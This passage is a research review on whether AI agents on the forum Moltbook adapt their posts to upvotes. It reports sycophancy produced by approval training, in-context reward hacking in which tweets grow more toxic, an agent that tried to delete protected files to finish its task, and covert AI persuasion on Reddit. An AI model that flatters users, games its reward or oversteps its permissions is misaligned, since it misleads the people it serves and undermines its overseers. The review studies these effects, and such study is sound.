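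OpenAI gave this explanation after the event and called it an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI gives no results for the same update without the thumbs signal. The case is consistent with approval training producing flattery, but it doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

It gives clearer evidence about testing. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went ahead because of the positive user results. Those results measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, so they were unlikely to reveal whether the model had learned to please people at the expense of good advice.

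### Training on forum votes and awards

Forum votes come mostly from onlookers, whereas a heart or a thumbs-up usually comes from the person the model is answering. Researchers have used forum votes as training data since well before Moltbook. In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four million Reddit comments. A comment earned a reward of 10 if its votes were positive and 0 if they were negative. Their method estimates the reward each possible next word is likely to lead to, and makes the words with higher estimates more probable.

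A classifier that predicts whether a comment will get positive votes gave comments from the model trained on votes an average of 9.83 out of 10, compared with 4.87 for a model trained only to imitate Reddit comments. The model trained on votes did worse on a toxicity filter, scoring −5 compared with −3.51 for the imitating model. The filter gives 0 to a harmless comment, −5 to a moderately toxic one and −10 to a toxic one.

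In the same experiment, a model that Snell and colleagues trained only to avoid toxicity scored 9.07 on predicted votes, nearly as high as the model trained on votes. This is evidence against the idea that Reddit's votes reward toxicity. The score of −5 also showed no variation, which may mean that the model was writing much the same comment every time.

Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, ran into exactly that problem when they tried to train a model on engagement from the social network Bluesky. Their system collects posts that link to articles and gives each one a score:

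score = 9 × reposts + 4 × replies + likes

It then subtracts the author's average score over up to five recent posts with links, so that people with many followers don't dominate the data. A post with 2 reposts, 3 replies and 10 likes scores 40. If the author's average is 25, the adjusted score is 15.

Because Krishnan and Evans could not publish thousands of test posts, they estimated how well a new post would do from its similarity to old ones. A program compares the new post with every post in the collection, multiplies each similarity by the old post's success on a scale from 0 to 1, and uses the highest result as the reward. A new post with a similarity of 0.8 to an old one whose success was 0.6 would get at least 0.48. The model is therefore rewarded for writing posts that resemble popular ones, and no reader reacts to anything it writes.

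For each article, the model wrote eight posts, and the training procedure compared their rewards:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

r_i is the reward for post i, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training makes posts with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative one less likely. During the first 80 steps of one run, the eight posts varied and the model learned from the differences. After about 100 steps, all eight had become identical and consisted of little more than the article's title and a link. Every reward then equalled the average, so A_i was zero and nothing pushed the model to write anything else. This was safe as well as stable, because the system also deducted points for faults such as repetition, and a bare title avoided most of the deductions. After the researchers increased the penalties, the model began to output its own instructions instead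 of a post.

Krishnan and Evans reduced the penalties and added measures to keep the posts varied. When they tested the trained model on six articles, it finished all its posts, compared with 67% for the original model, and its rating for "engagement quality" rose from 3.1 to 4.7 out of 5. They describe these results as qualitative observations and left testing with real users for later. The model was also tiny, with half a billion weights. Still, their examples show the kind of style it was learning. For an article about DoorDash's $3.9 billion purchase of the delivery company Deliveroo, the original model wrote several paragraphs of summary. A trained version opened with "Exciting news!" and wrote that it couldn't wait to see what would happen.

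Researchers at the University of Zurich trained a model on a forum's approval and then tested it on the same forum. The forum was r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster gives it an award called a delta. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written comments there without telling the community. The extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that one of the three groups of comments came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on earlier comments that had won deltas.

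That group's comments won deltas 9% of the time, compared with 17% for models that saw only the post and 18% for models that also received guesses about the poster's age, sex, politics and other characteristics. All three did better than the human baseline of 3%. The estimates are imprecise because they are based on only 478 posts. The plausible range for the fine-tuned model was 5% to 14%, which slightly overlaps the range of 12% to 23% for the models that saw only the post.

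The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the untuned groups used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B as well as GPT-4o, and their advantage may have come from those other models. But there is also a plausible reason why training on winners could fail. In El and Zou's experiment, the model wrote both posts, so the winner differed from the loser mainly in ways that readers could judge. The Zurich model learned from comments by people, which differ from a language model's usual writing in many ways, most of which may have nothing to do with persuasion. Training on them would make the model write more like a successful Reddit user, which is a disadvantage if its usual style is already more persuasive.

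A delta is also a different reward from an upvote, because it records that one particular person reconsidered an opinion. The accounts collected upvotes too, with more than 10,000 comment karma in total, but the abstract doesn't give separate totals for each group.

The forum's moderators called the experiment unauthorised. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but that the principal investigator had received a warning. The bots had posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

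### Would these habits appear on a forum for agents?

Agents on Moltbook may have picked up some of these habits when their models were trained on human ratings. If Reddit votes also helped select or score a model's training text, the model might lean towards styles that Reddit users like. The experiment by Snell and colleagues shows that votes can shape a model when they are its only target. Commercial models are trained on many targets, and a weak signal may have only a slight effect. At Meta, the lower weight on hearts made the chatbot more cheerful without producing the repeated goodbyes.

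Warmth and agreement are the habits that companies are most likely to have trained into their models, since these please the person in a private chat. They would fit the fact that agents on Moltbook almost never disagree openly. They explain posts that provoke or manipulate much less well, and they don't obviously explain the agents' interest in consciousness.

A habit learned in training should appear in an agent's first post, before anyone has voted, and agents that use the same model should tend to share it. It should not grow stronger as an agent earns karma. If an agent's writing changes after its own posts do well, training before release can't be the whole explanation, and the agent may be adapting to its scores without being retrained.

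An owner could blur this distinction by retraining an agent on the votes its posts receive. This is possible with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and change, and it need not be expensive. El and Zou needed one to two hours on a single graphics processor for each training run, and Krishnan and Evans trained their much smaller model for 200 steps in about 20 minutes. Getting enough votes would be harder, because so many posts on Moltbook receive none. The owner would probably have to train the agent on other agents' popular posts as well.

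## Does an agent chase votes when it can see its scores but is not retrained?

An agent with fixed weights will write for engagement if someone tells it to, and in experiments its posts often became more toxic when it did. It is much less clear whether an agent does this merely because it can see its scores. The most closely related experiments suggest that a model copies the text in its context window far more readily than it learns from the scores attached to that text.

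### How a score can affect the next post

Suppose an agent's software puts its last three posts in the context window with their votes: a technical note with 2, a musing on consciousness with 41, and a greeting with 0. The model then draws its fourth post from this distribution:

π(next post | instructions, (post₁, score₁), (post₂, score₂), (post₃, score₃))

π gives the probability of each possible post, which can shift as the list of posts and scores grows.

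If the fourth post is another musing on consciousness, the agent may be responding to the 41 votes. But it could also be imitating the earlier musing, which it might have done without seeing a score. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment has to change the scores and keep the posts the same.

The answer also depends on the agent's instructions and on whose scores it sees. An agent may have been told to raise its score, or it may see its scores without having that goal. It may also see only other agents' popular posts, as when it reads a ranked feed and never looks up its own results. The popular claim about Moltbook is mainly about agents that see their scores and start chasing votes unprompted, which is the case researchers have studied least.

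### Agents told to win engagement

In an early demonstration, *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Pan, Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 as a Twitter agent that tried to make its tweets more engaging, and the tweets became more toxic. In-context reward hacking means that a model gets better at a stated goal over repeated rounds, without any change to its weights, while causing harm that the goal leaves out. In another of their tests, an agent running on GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files to complete its task.

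Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, repeated the tweet task with four models. In each round, the model received its previous tweet and an instruction to make it more engaging. An automatic tool then scored the new version for toxicity. To see whether toxicity tended to rise during a run, the researchers calculated:

κ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of versions of the tweet, C is the number of pairs in which the later version was more toxic, and D is the number in which it was less toxic. If four versions score 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.15, toxicity rises in five of the six pairs and falls in one, so κ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Any run with κ above zero counted as a rise. If toxicity drifted at random, about half the runs would count as rises.

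Toxicity rose in 55% of runs with GPT-3.5, 69% with Qwen2.5-72B, 76% with GPT-4 and 85% with Llama-3.1-405B. The average κ was above zero for all four models by more than chance would easily explain. But the percentages don't measure the size of the increase, so a run that started almost harmless and became very slightly more toxic counts as much as one that ended in abuse.

Tweets could also become more engaging without becoming more toxic. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4 list the safety risks of a tweet's topic and then generate several candidates. GPT-4o chose the one that best balanced safety and effectiveness. Toxicity now rose in only 37% of runs, while the engagement ratings kept climbing. GPT-3.5 gave those ratings, and the experiment involved no human readers or votes, so it shows how a model writes to get higher ratings from another model.

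In a variant of the experiment that is closer to a forum, four copies of a model each wrote a tweet, GPT-3.5 picked the most engaging one, and all four copies used it as the starting point for the next round. This continued for ten rounds. Toxicity rose in 69% of these runs with GPT-4 and 50% with GPT-3.5, slightly less often than when the same models worked alone. The experiment gives no sign that competition made the problem worse, although Wan and colleagues describe the result as strong reinforcement of harm through competition.

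The tweet agents had a goal but no running score. In *Learning to Make Friends* (Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu, 2025), 30 agents running on GPT-4o mini had both. They discussed climate change for 15 rounds, took three actions per round, and could like or dislike one another's posts. The researchers defined five rewards, including one for finding new information and one for receiving friendly replies. The reward most like karma was for self-presentation:

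R = (1 − β) × (posts / actions) + β × F

F = ½ × (1 + tanh(L / (29 × posts)))

L is the number of likes minus dislikes on the agent's posts in that round, and 29 is the number of other agents. The tanh function keeps F between 0 and 1, and β sets how much approval counts compared with the amount of posting. The formula for F treats an agent that makes no posts as having made one.

An agent can easily raise this reward without getting any votes. If β is 0.5, an agent that uses all three actions to post and gets no votes scores 0.75, while one that posts once, comments twice and gets a like from every other agent scores 0.61. A rising self-presentation score may therefore mean that an agent posted more, not that it learned what others liked.

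Scores generally rose over the 15 rounds. Some agents also had a "coach", a second prompt that suggested how to raise their rewards. The coach sped up some of the early learning but made little difference to most of the final scores. Rewards that depended on other agents' cooperation were the hardest to improve. Schneider and colleagues compared agents with and without the coach but did not test agents that received false scores, so their results can't show whether seeing the scores had any effect beyond that of the instructions.

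Evidence on newer models comes from related tasks. *COBALT* (2026) reports that recent models still showed a considerable amount of in-context reward hacking when they revised code in response to faulty test results. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of repeatedly rewriting documents solely to rank higher. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked documents that answered the same query. A program then compared the top tenth with the rest on 25 features, such as length, readability and citation density, and picked the five that best distinguished the two groups. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote roughly 29% of the lower-ranked documents to bring them closer to the top tenth on those five features. The cycle ran 20 times in each of six subject areas.

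A third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. Gao and colleagues then measured the correlation between a document's closeness to the winning style and its quality ratings, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation fell in all six areas, by 0.07 on average. For general web documents, it fell from 0.20 to 0.10.

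Rewriting alone doesn't seem to explain the fall in correlation. When GPT-5.4-mini aimed at randomly chosen features instead, the correlation hardly changed for retail and debate documents and fell by 0.036 for news. With the ranking-based targets, it fell by 0.047 for retail, 0.065 for debate and 0.104 for news.

The documents' average quality hardly changed in several areas and rose in retail, but the winning style became a less reliable sign of quality. The same could happen on a forum if authors copied the style of upvoted posts. The posts might be as good as before, but readers would learn less about a post's quality from its style. However, the experiment can't show that authors would choose to do this, because the researchers wrote the goal of ranking higher into the rewriting instructions.

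### Agents that see their scores without a goal

A direct test would show agents the votes on their own posts, give them no goal, and vary the votes at random. Experiments of this kind are hard to find. The closest evidence is about whether models learn from scores in context at all, and it comes mostly from tasks with correct answers.

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, argue that models learn from scores they can see, without being retrained. They gave a model all its earlier answers to a task, with a numerical score for each, and found that its answers improved as the record grew. An agent could adapt to karma in this way if it had a record of its posts and a reason to improve their scores.

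*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) found the same improvement and then tested whether the scores caused it. The experiments used programming problems and ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. The record contained the true scores in some runs, and random scores, no scores or flipped scores in others. Flipping made the best attempts appear to be the worst; on a scale from 0 to 1, for example, a score of 0.9 became 0.1.

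A model given flipped scores still did much better than one with no record of earlier attempts and, on the programming problems, only slightly worse than one given true scores. If it had relied on the scores, it should have done badly. Random scores and missing scores worked about as well as true ones. In a further test with six models, the researchers kept the earlier attempts fixed and changed only the scores. True scores beat both random and flipped scores in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem.

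They also checked how often a model repeated one of its earlier programs. The table shows the rates for the lowest- and highest-scoring programs in the record.

| What the model saw | Wrote the worst program again | Wrote the best program again |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Earlier programs without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Earlier programs with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, but with this program's score flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |

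As expected, a low score made the model less likely to repeat the worst program, and a high score made it more likely to repeat the best one. But even with its low score attached, the worst program appeared more than three times as often as when the model saw only the problem.

Kwon and colleagues put the largest effect of a score at about 14% of the effect of seeing the program, using a measure based on the probability of each word. That figure uses the worst program as its reference. In the table, adding scores raised repetition of the best program by 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points from seeing it without a score. So scores may matter more when they mark success than when they mark failure. The order of the record had an even larger effect. The model repeated the best program 13.2% of the time when it came last.

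*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found an even clearer case of copying in small models that call software tools. When a call failed, the command and its error message stayed in the context window. The models then repeated the command exactly on 19% of items, compared with none before the failure. Most of this effect came from the presence of the command rather than the content of the error message.

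If posts work like programs, an agent that reads its own history will tend to write more of the same, including more of what nobody upvoted. This would look like the repetition that Lai and colleagues measured on Moltbook, and it could occur without any votes. A popular post would have some extra influence because of its score, and perhaps more from being the latest in the list.

Votes may influence posts more than scores influence programs, though. A model has its own idea of what correct code looks like, so it may have little need of a score. It knows less about what a particular forum will upvote, so it could rely more on the votes. Kwon and colleagues also tested no model with more than 100 billion weights. On the other hand, their ScienceWorld prompt told the model to imitate its higher-scoring attempts. If true scores added so little there, they might add even less for an agent that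 isn't told to improve.

An agent could chase votes even if raw scores had little effect on it, if it wrote notes about what scored well in a memory file unprompted and then followed them. A note such as "posts about consciousness do well" turns a score into something like an instruction, which the model can follow without seeing the original post. Kwon and colleagues mainly studied records of complete attempts. When they replaced the full programs with written summaries of the attempts, the model no longer repeated its earlier programs at an unusual rate. They didn't test whether false scores would produce misleading summaries.

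### Agents that read other agents' popular posts

Agents reading a feed often favour posts that others have already approved. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) simulated 558 agents, all running on Qwen-8B, on a copy of the Chinese social network Weibo. Each agent saw about 7 to 33 posts at a time, with the number of likes and reposts on each, and could like, repost or quote a post, or just read it.

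Agents were much more likely to react to popular posts. In the simplest condition, a one-unit rise in the logarithm of a post's earlier engagement multiplied the odds of a reaction by about 102. For a post with a 6% chance of a reaction, the chance would rise to about 87%. This association doesn't show that the displayed counts caused the reactions, because Peng and colleagues let likes and reposts build up naturally. A post that appealed to the first agents would probably have appealed to later ones even if the counts had been hidden.

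Changing the instructions had a large effect on how often agents liked posts. When the prompt didn't describe normal behaviour, agents liked between 4% and 10% of the posts they saw, depending on the length of the feed. When it described liking as the most common reaction, they liked 15% to 25%. A simulation's engagement patterns can therefore change just because its designers describe the typical user differently.

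Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested the effect of visible recommendation counts by adapting Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose songs by unknown bands. Each agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some groups of agents could also see how many recommendations each song had already received, while others saw no counts. The experiment used 168,480 agents across 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

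The researchers measured how far the counts changed a group's choices with this formula:

D = Σ p(i) × log(p(i) / q(i))

p(i) is song i's share of all recommendations when counts were visible, and q(i) is its share when they were hidden. The sum runs over all the songs, and D is zero if the counts changed nothing. With only two songs that split the recommendations evenly when counts were hidden, a split of 90% to 10% with visible counts would give D = 0.37.

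Visible counts changed the choices of all 13 models, even when the titles were in random order. The average D was about nine times the figure from the original human experiment in random order, and about four times the human figure when the list was sorted by popularity. The comparison is rough because the human participants listened to songs and chose how many to try. More capable models were less influenced by the counts, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure with the sorted list.

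In *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), an item's position in the feed affected whether agents endorsed it more than its visible likes did. Agents browsed a 48-item feed modelled on Moltbook and chose which items to endorse. The researchers shuffled the order every time and varied the number of likes, which they sometimes hid. Agents chose almost entirely from the first few items, even when items far down the feed displayed many likes. Among those first few, items with some likes were endorsed more often than items with none, but additional likes made no consistent difference.

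Pierucci and colleagues give only a summary of this experiment, without the names of the models or the number of agents, so it is hard to judge how widely the result applies. Hashemi and colleagues found the opposite pattern for position. When counts were hidden, most of their models chose about equally from all parts of the list. This may be because their agents had to pick exactly four items from a list of short titles, while the feed agents could stop after endorsing whatever came first. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

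Instructions can also produce a preference for the top of the feed. The prompt in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) included the statement that agents were more likely to engage with posts higher in the feed, so any such preference in that simulation would partly reflect the instruction. The prompt in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) avoided this problem because its instructions were to engage with relevant or interesting posts, with no mention of position.

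Hiding the numbers may not change much if other platform features still favour the same accounts. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), hiding social statistics barely changed the structure of a simulated network. Agents with stronger partisan identities gained more followers and reposts, which the study attributes largely to emotional and partisan reposting.

### From reading to writing

None of these reading experiments shows that agents write differently to win approval. The songs and the items in the news feed were fixed in advance. The agents on the simulated Weibo could add comments when they quoted a post, but the researchers analysed how often they did so and not what they wrote.

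Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, examined what agents wrote. They ran 448 trials, each with 12 agents that posted about a question of platform policy, such as whether to label AI-generated content. Over six rounds, each agent wrote posts of up to 180 characters and voted on other agents' posts. The researchers fixed their plan before looking at the results, which made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

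Half of the trials can be used to measure the effect of an ordinary feed. In 112 of these, agents saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by likes. In the 112 matching trials, they saw only the topic. The other half tested whether a hostile message persuaded agents better when it came from four accounts instead of one, and found no reliable advantage.

To compare the wording of two final posts, the researchers turned each into a list of numbers, one for each word, with less weight on words that appeared in many of the posts. They then calculated the cosine similarity:

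similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists. Posts with no words in common score 0, and posts that use the same words in the same proportions score 1. The ranked feed raised the average similarity by 0.0082 for four smaller models (plausible range 0.004 to 0.012) and by 0.0109 for three larger ones (0.007 to 0.015). Some increase is therefore likely in both groups, but it is very small. Even the larger models were small by current standards, with no more than about 14 billion weights.

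The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of votes. Agents with a feed saw other agents' posts, while the control group saw none, so the similarity could come from reading those posts. Usman and Williamson say that the next experiment needs a group that sees other agents' posts without the ranking. Even then, a feed ranked by likes can show everyone the same few posts, so agents might use similar words because they had read the same posts, whether or not those posts were popular.

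The measure also compares the agents' final posts with one another, not with the most-liked posts, so it can show that agents came to sound more alike but not that they moved towards what voters preferred. Similar wording also did not mean similar opinions. Agents running on the smaller models were somewhat less likely to keep a minority view when they had a feed, but the result for the larger models was inconclusive.

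Some designs make it easier to rule out that an agent is responding to its own score. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes a simulated technology forum where the feed ranks posts by total reactions, including dislikes, but never shows agents their own posts. If the agents' writing changed, the cause could be the posts they read or a change in their interests, but not the votes on their own posts.

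Votes from agents also depend partly on luck, as human votes do. In the song experiment, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the groups without counts did. This was true of all 13 models when the list was sorted by popularity, and of 12 when the order was random.

Agents clearly change their writing when told to win engagement, and reading a ranked feed may make their wording slightly more alike. But in experiments without such a goal, the large effects are on what agents choose to read and endorse, and none of these experiments shows agents changing their own posts to earn more votes.

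## Did agents on Moltbook change their posts after being upvoted?

Agents on Moltbook changed what they wrote over time, but there is little sign that upvotes caused the change. Two studies of the forum's first month reached opposite conclusions. Feng and colleagues concluded that agents respond strongly to upvotes, posting more and drifting from their declared personas after a successful post. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Ming Li, Xirui Li and Tianyi Zhou found that agents' later posts did not move towards the ones that had scored well. Both teams used the same small program to represent the meaning of posts as lists of numbers, so they disagree mainly because they compared different things.

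### Did agents post more after their best post?

Feng and colleagues found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what share of its posts came afterwards. The share was about 60% for agents with the most karma and fell to about 35% further down the karma ranking. Among agents with karma of five or less, the share varied too much to interpret because they had posted so little. The researchers took this as evidence that social rewards make agents post more, especially popular agents.

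To interpret these shares, one needs to know what chance alone would give. Suppose votes have no effect, and an agent's best post is equally likely to be any of its n posts. If the best post is number k, then n − k posts follow it. The average over every k from 1 to n is (n − 1)/2 posts, so the expected share is:

(n − 1) / (2n)

The expected share is 33% for agents with three posts, 37.5% for four, 45% for ten and 49% for fifty. So 35% is about the share expected by chance for agents with three or four posts. Agents that post more have more opportunities to earn karma, so high-karma agents will usually have a higher expected share. Part of the difference between popular and unpopular agents would therefore appear even if no agent ever saw a vote.

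Chance alone can't explain 60%, because the formula always gives less than 50%. Something must have made the best posts come early. For example, an agent with ten posts reaches 60% if its best one is the fourth. But this can happen without agents reacting to upvotes. Older posts have had longer to collect votes by the time researchers copy the record, and if two posts tie, most software picks the earlier one. The first posts may also have had an unusually large audience. Three days after the launch, the homepage showed about ten registered agents for every post, while the data that Feng and colleagues assembled contained about seven posts for every agent by the end of February.

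The share of posts made after an agent's peak also doesn't measure how fast the agent was posting. An agent that posts once a day for 20 days and peaks on the eighth day will have 60% of its posts after its peak, although its pace never changed. Comparing posts per day before and after the peak would be better, but would have to allow for the shorter interval between checks from 5 February.

### Did upvotes draw agents away from their personas?

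The second test covered 9,214 agents with a persona description of at least 50 characters, at least three posts, and at least one post that scored above zero. Feng and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each agent's persona and its posts, and compared the average before and after its highest-scoring post. The mean similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and for 71% of agents, posts became less similar to the persona. Agents whose top posts had scored higher were more likely to show a drop.

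If agents were equally likely to move towards or away from their personas, about 50% would show a drop, give or take one percentage point, so the 71% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test also compares each agent with itself, which avoids a common problem in studies of changing populations. For instance, Chen and colleagues found that Moltbook's overall tone became more positive as casual participants left, which could happen even if no agent changed its tone.

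But the test counts any change after an agent's best post as a possible effect of the votes, and the study's data show that agents move away from their personas anyway. In the paper's first version, which covers the forum's first two weeks, Feng and colleagues followed agents active for at least five days in a row. The average similarity between an agent's persona and everything it had written so far fell from 0.526 after the first day to 0.506, 0.494, 0.488 and 0.484 after the next four.

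Because these are running averages, they understate the change. If agents wrote the same amount every day, their writing on the fifth day alone would have an average similarity of about 0.47 (5 × 0.484 − 4 × 0.488 = 0.468). That is a fall of nearly 0.06 from the first day, or about two-thirds of the drop that Feng and colleagues found around the best post, and this analysis ignores votes.

Early peaks would make this problem worse. New agents often start by introducing themselves, and an introduction tends to resemble the agent's description. If the best post comes early, the "before" group contains mostly introductions, while the "after" group contains all the agent's later posts.

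A surge in cryptocurrency posts in February could have had a similar effect. Li, Li and Zhou found thousands of posts that created, or "minted", joke currencies known as memecoins. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which describes one of the ten collections that Feng and colleagues combined, classes 64.1% of posts as related to cryptocurrency. A minting post has little in common with the persona of an agent that normally writes about, say, programming.

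Suppose such an agent's ordinary posts have a similarity of 0.5 to its persona, and its minting posts have a similarity of 0.05. It writes two ordinary posts, then its most upvoted post, then four more ordinary posts and three minting posts. Its average similarity falls from 0.5 before the most upvoted post to 0.31 after it, even though its ordinary posts haven't changed. If it wrote the minting posts to get tokens, the upvotes didn't cause the drop.

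An owner can also change an agent's subject. One man told Lai and colleagues that he had started his agent on food affordability, then broadened its focus to finance when its responses became repetitive. If his agent's public description still mentioned only food, the test would count the change as drift from its persona.

The stronger drift among highly upvoted agents doesn't show that upvotes caused it either. An agent that posts a hundred times has more chances to write a highly upvoted post than one that posts three times. Feng and colleagues found that the most active agents' writing was also the least like their personas, so frequent posting could explain both the higher peak in upvotes and the greater drift.

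The running averages stay near 0.5, while the averages around the best post are 0.345 and 0.256, and this difference is unexplained. The running averages include comments, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, since posts and comments were about equally similar to personas.

The entry requirements would admit agents whose best post was their first or last, even though these agents have no posts to average on one side of the peak. The calculation may have counted the empty side as zero, which would make the averages before and after the peak too low. The drop could then be too large if more best posts came last, or too small if more came first.

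The test's most basic limitation is that it never compares an agent's later writing with the post that won the votes. If a coding assistant gets 40 upvotes for an essay on consciousness and then posts only greetings, it has moved away from both its persona and what its audience liked. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) treats persona drift as the way agents "shift further toward approval-seeking". A drop in similarity to the persona can't show this, because it doesn't measure what the agent is moving towards.

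### Did agents move towards the posts that scored well?

Li, Li and Zhou tested the direction of the change. They took an agent's posts in order and divided them into groups of ten. Within each group, they picked out the three posts with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. They then checked whether the next ten posts had moved towards the best three and away from the worst three. They call the result net progress:

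NP = [d(next, worst) − d(current, worst)] − [d(next, best) − d(current, best)]

Here d is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity), so smaller values mean two texts are more alike. "Current" and "next" are the average positions of the two groups of ten posts, and "best" and "worst" are those of the two groups of three. If an agent is learning from its scores, NP should be positive.

The distances in this example are invented:

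| Distance from | Current ten posts | Next ten posts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best three | 0.10 | 0.16 | +0.06 |
| Worst three | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 |

The next ten posts are further from both groups, as expected, because the best and worst posts come from the current ten and any new set will tend to be further away. But the distance from the worst posts grew by 0.10 and the distance from the best posts by only 0.06, so NP is 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04. Subtracting removes the general movement and leaves the part that could reflect the scores.

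A single agent could easily get 0.04 by luck. To measure the effect of luck, Li, Li and Zhou made a shuffled baseline. They kept the ten posts in order but reassigned the scores at random, then picked new "best" and "worst" posts and recalculated NP. Any post is then as likely to land among the best three as among the worst three, so the shuffled values average zero. Their spread shows how far NP can stray from zero by chance.

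The real values were centred on zero and almost exactly matched the shuffled ones. Li, Li and Zhou got the same result when they compared posts by their words and short phrases instead of their meaning. Knowing which posts had scored well did not help predict what an agent would write next.

The study also looked for change without using scores, by comparing the first and second halves of each agent's posts for agents with at least ten posts. The change was generally modest, and the most active agents changed least. Agents' posts changed in different directions, and were as likely to move away from the forum's average content as towards it. If votes had been drawing most agents towards the same few themes, their posts should have changed in more similar ways.

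*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* was on the programme of a conference in May 2026, where the summary attributed "human-like socialization dynamics" to agent societies, the opposite of what Li, Li and Zhou found.

### What could the net progress test have missed?

The test probably left out most of the agents that posted. An agent needs at least 20 posts to have two groups of ten, but Li, Li and Zhou's data contained only about seven posts per author. *Behind the Prompt* (2026), which covers roughly the same period, found that about 7% of agents had written more than 20 posts, though that figure may be a little low because the dataset contained only about half of the forum's posts. The agents in the test may also have been less responsive than the rest, since the most active agents changed least.

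Scores were also poor feedback. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9% of posts had no upvotes and 99.1% had no downvotes, so the "worst" posts were mostly ones that other agents had ignored. If votes fell independently on posts at that rate, nearly nine groups in ten would contain at least four posts with no upvotes, and the choice of the worst three would be largely arbitrary. The best three might have only one or two votes each, which would give an agent little reason to write differently. These problems make a real response harder to detect. A test limited to agents with one outstanding success would be more sensitive, but such successes are rare, with only 1,174 posts in the *Observatory Archive* scoring above 100.

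Shuffling also fails to control for timing, because it breaks the link between a post's score and its place in the sequence as well as the link between its score and its content. If the older posts in a group of ten have had longer to collect votes, the best three will tend to be older ones. An agent whose writing drifts for any reason will usually stay closer to its recent posts, so it will appear to be moving away from its successes. This could cancel out a real response to votes and leave an average near zero.

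An agent may also write its next posts before the votes arrive. If it posts every half hour, it can write ten posts in five hours, but the researchers use scores that may have built up over several days. The data can therefore show a post as successful even though the agent could not have known that when it wrote the next one.

The test may also miss changes in tone. The program that represents a post's meaning is better at detecting a new subject than a more provocative way of discussing the same one. Comparing words and phrases would catch a favourite slogan or a repeated opening, but an agent can become more flattering or combative without repeating itself.

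An average of zero also doesn't rule out a minority of agents that responded to upvotes. If one agent in twenty had a net progress of 0.04 and the rest had none, the average would be 0.002. The paper presents its result as two overlapping distributions and doesn't estimate the largest effect they could hide. Some owners did care about votes. The man who broadened his agent's focus from food to finance wanted it to stand out from the others and also cared about "attention and karma".

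Finally, the data predate the new checklist of about 1 March, which included looking at activity on the agent's own posts. Li, Li and Zhou's data end on 8 February, and Feng and colleagues' on 28 February. An agent following the old checklist could easily have gone for weeks without seeing its own scores. The lack of a response in February is therefore weak evidence about what agents do when they know their scores.

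### How both results can be true

Both findings can be true if agents drift from their personas in directions that have little to do with their scores. The coding assistant that turns to greetings after its popular essay would count as drifting in Feng and colleagues' test, but in Li, Li and Zhou's test its posts would not move closer to the essay that succeeded. Time, minted tokens and owners' edits could all produce this pattern across the forum.

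Together, the studies make it unlikely that most active agents in February were steadily making their posts more like their earlier upvoted posts. The evidence against a response is weaker for agents with three to 19 posts, which were eligible for the persona test but not the net progress test. The studies also don't show whether upvotes made agents post more often, because Li, Li and Zhou did not study posting frequency, and Feng and colleagues' measure can't separate posting frequency from the timing of the best post.

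An agent could also copy other agents' popular posts without learning anything from the votes on its own. Neither test measures this directly. Agents' posts did not shift in a common direction, which makes it less likely that agents across the forum were heavily copying the same posts, but agents in different submolts could still have been copying different popular posts.

### What better controls show

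Lai and colleagues compared agents of different ages in the same week, using data up to 15 June, to separate the effects of ageing from those of events on the forum, such as the token flood. They found that older agents' writing was less varied than newer agents', by 0.010 for each additional week of age. The writing of human Reddit users did not become less varied over the same number of weeks.

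Of the 2,612 agents that Lai and colleagues followed for at least four weeks, 65% became more repetitive, but the trend was statistically clear for only 13%. The study measured variety, not personas or votes, so its result can't be subtracted from the drop that Feng and colleagues found. But it shows that an agent's later posts are likely to differ from its earlier ones whether or not a popular post comes in between.

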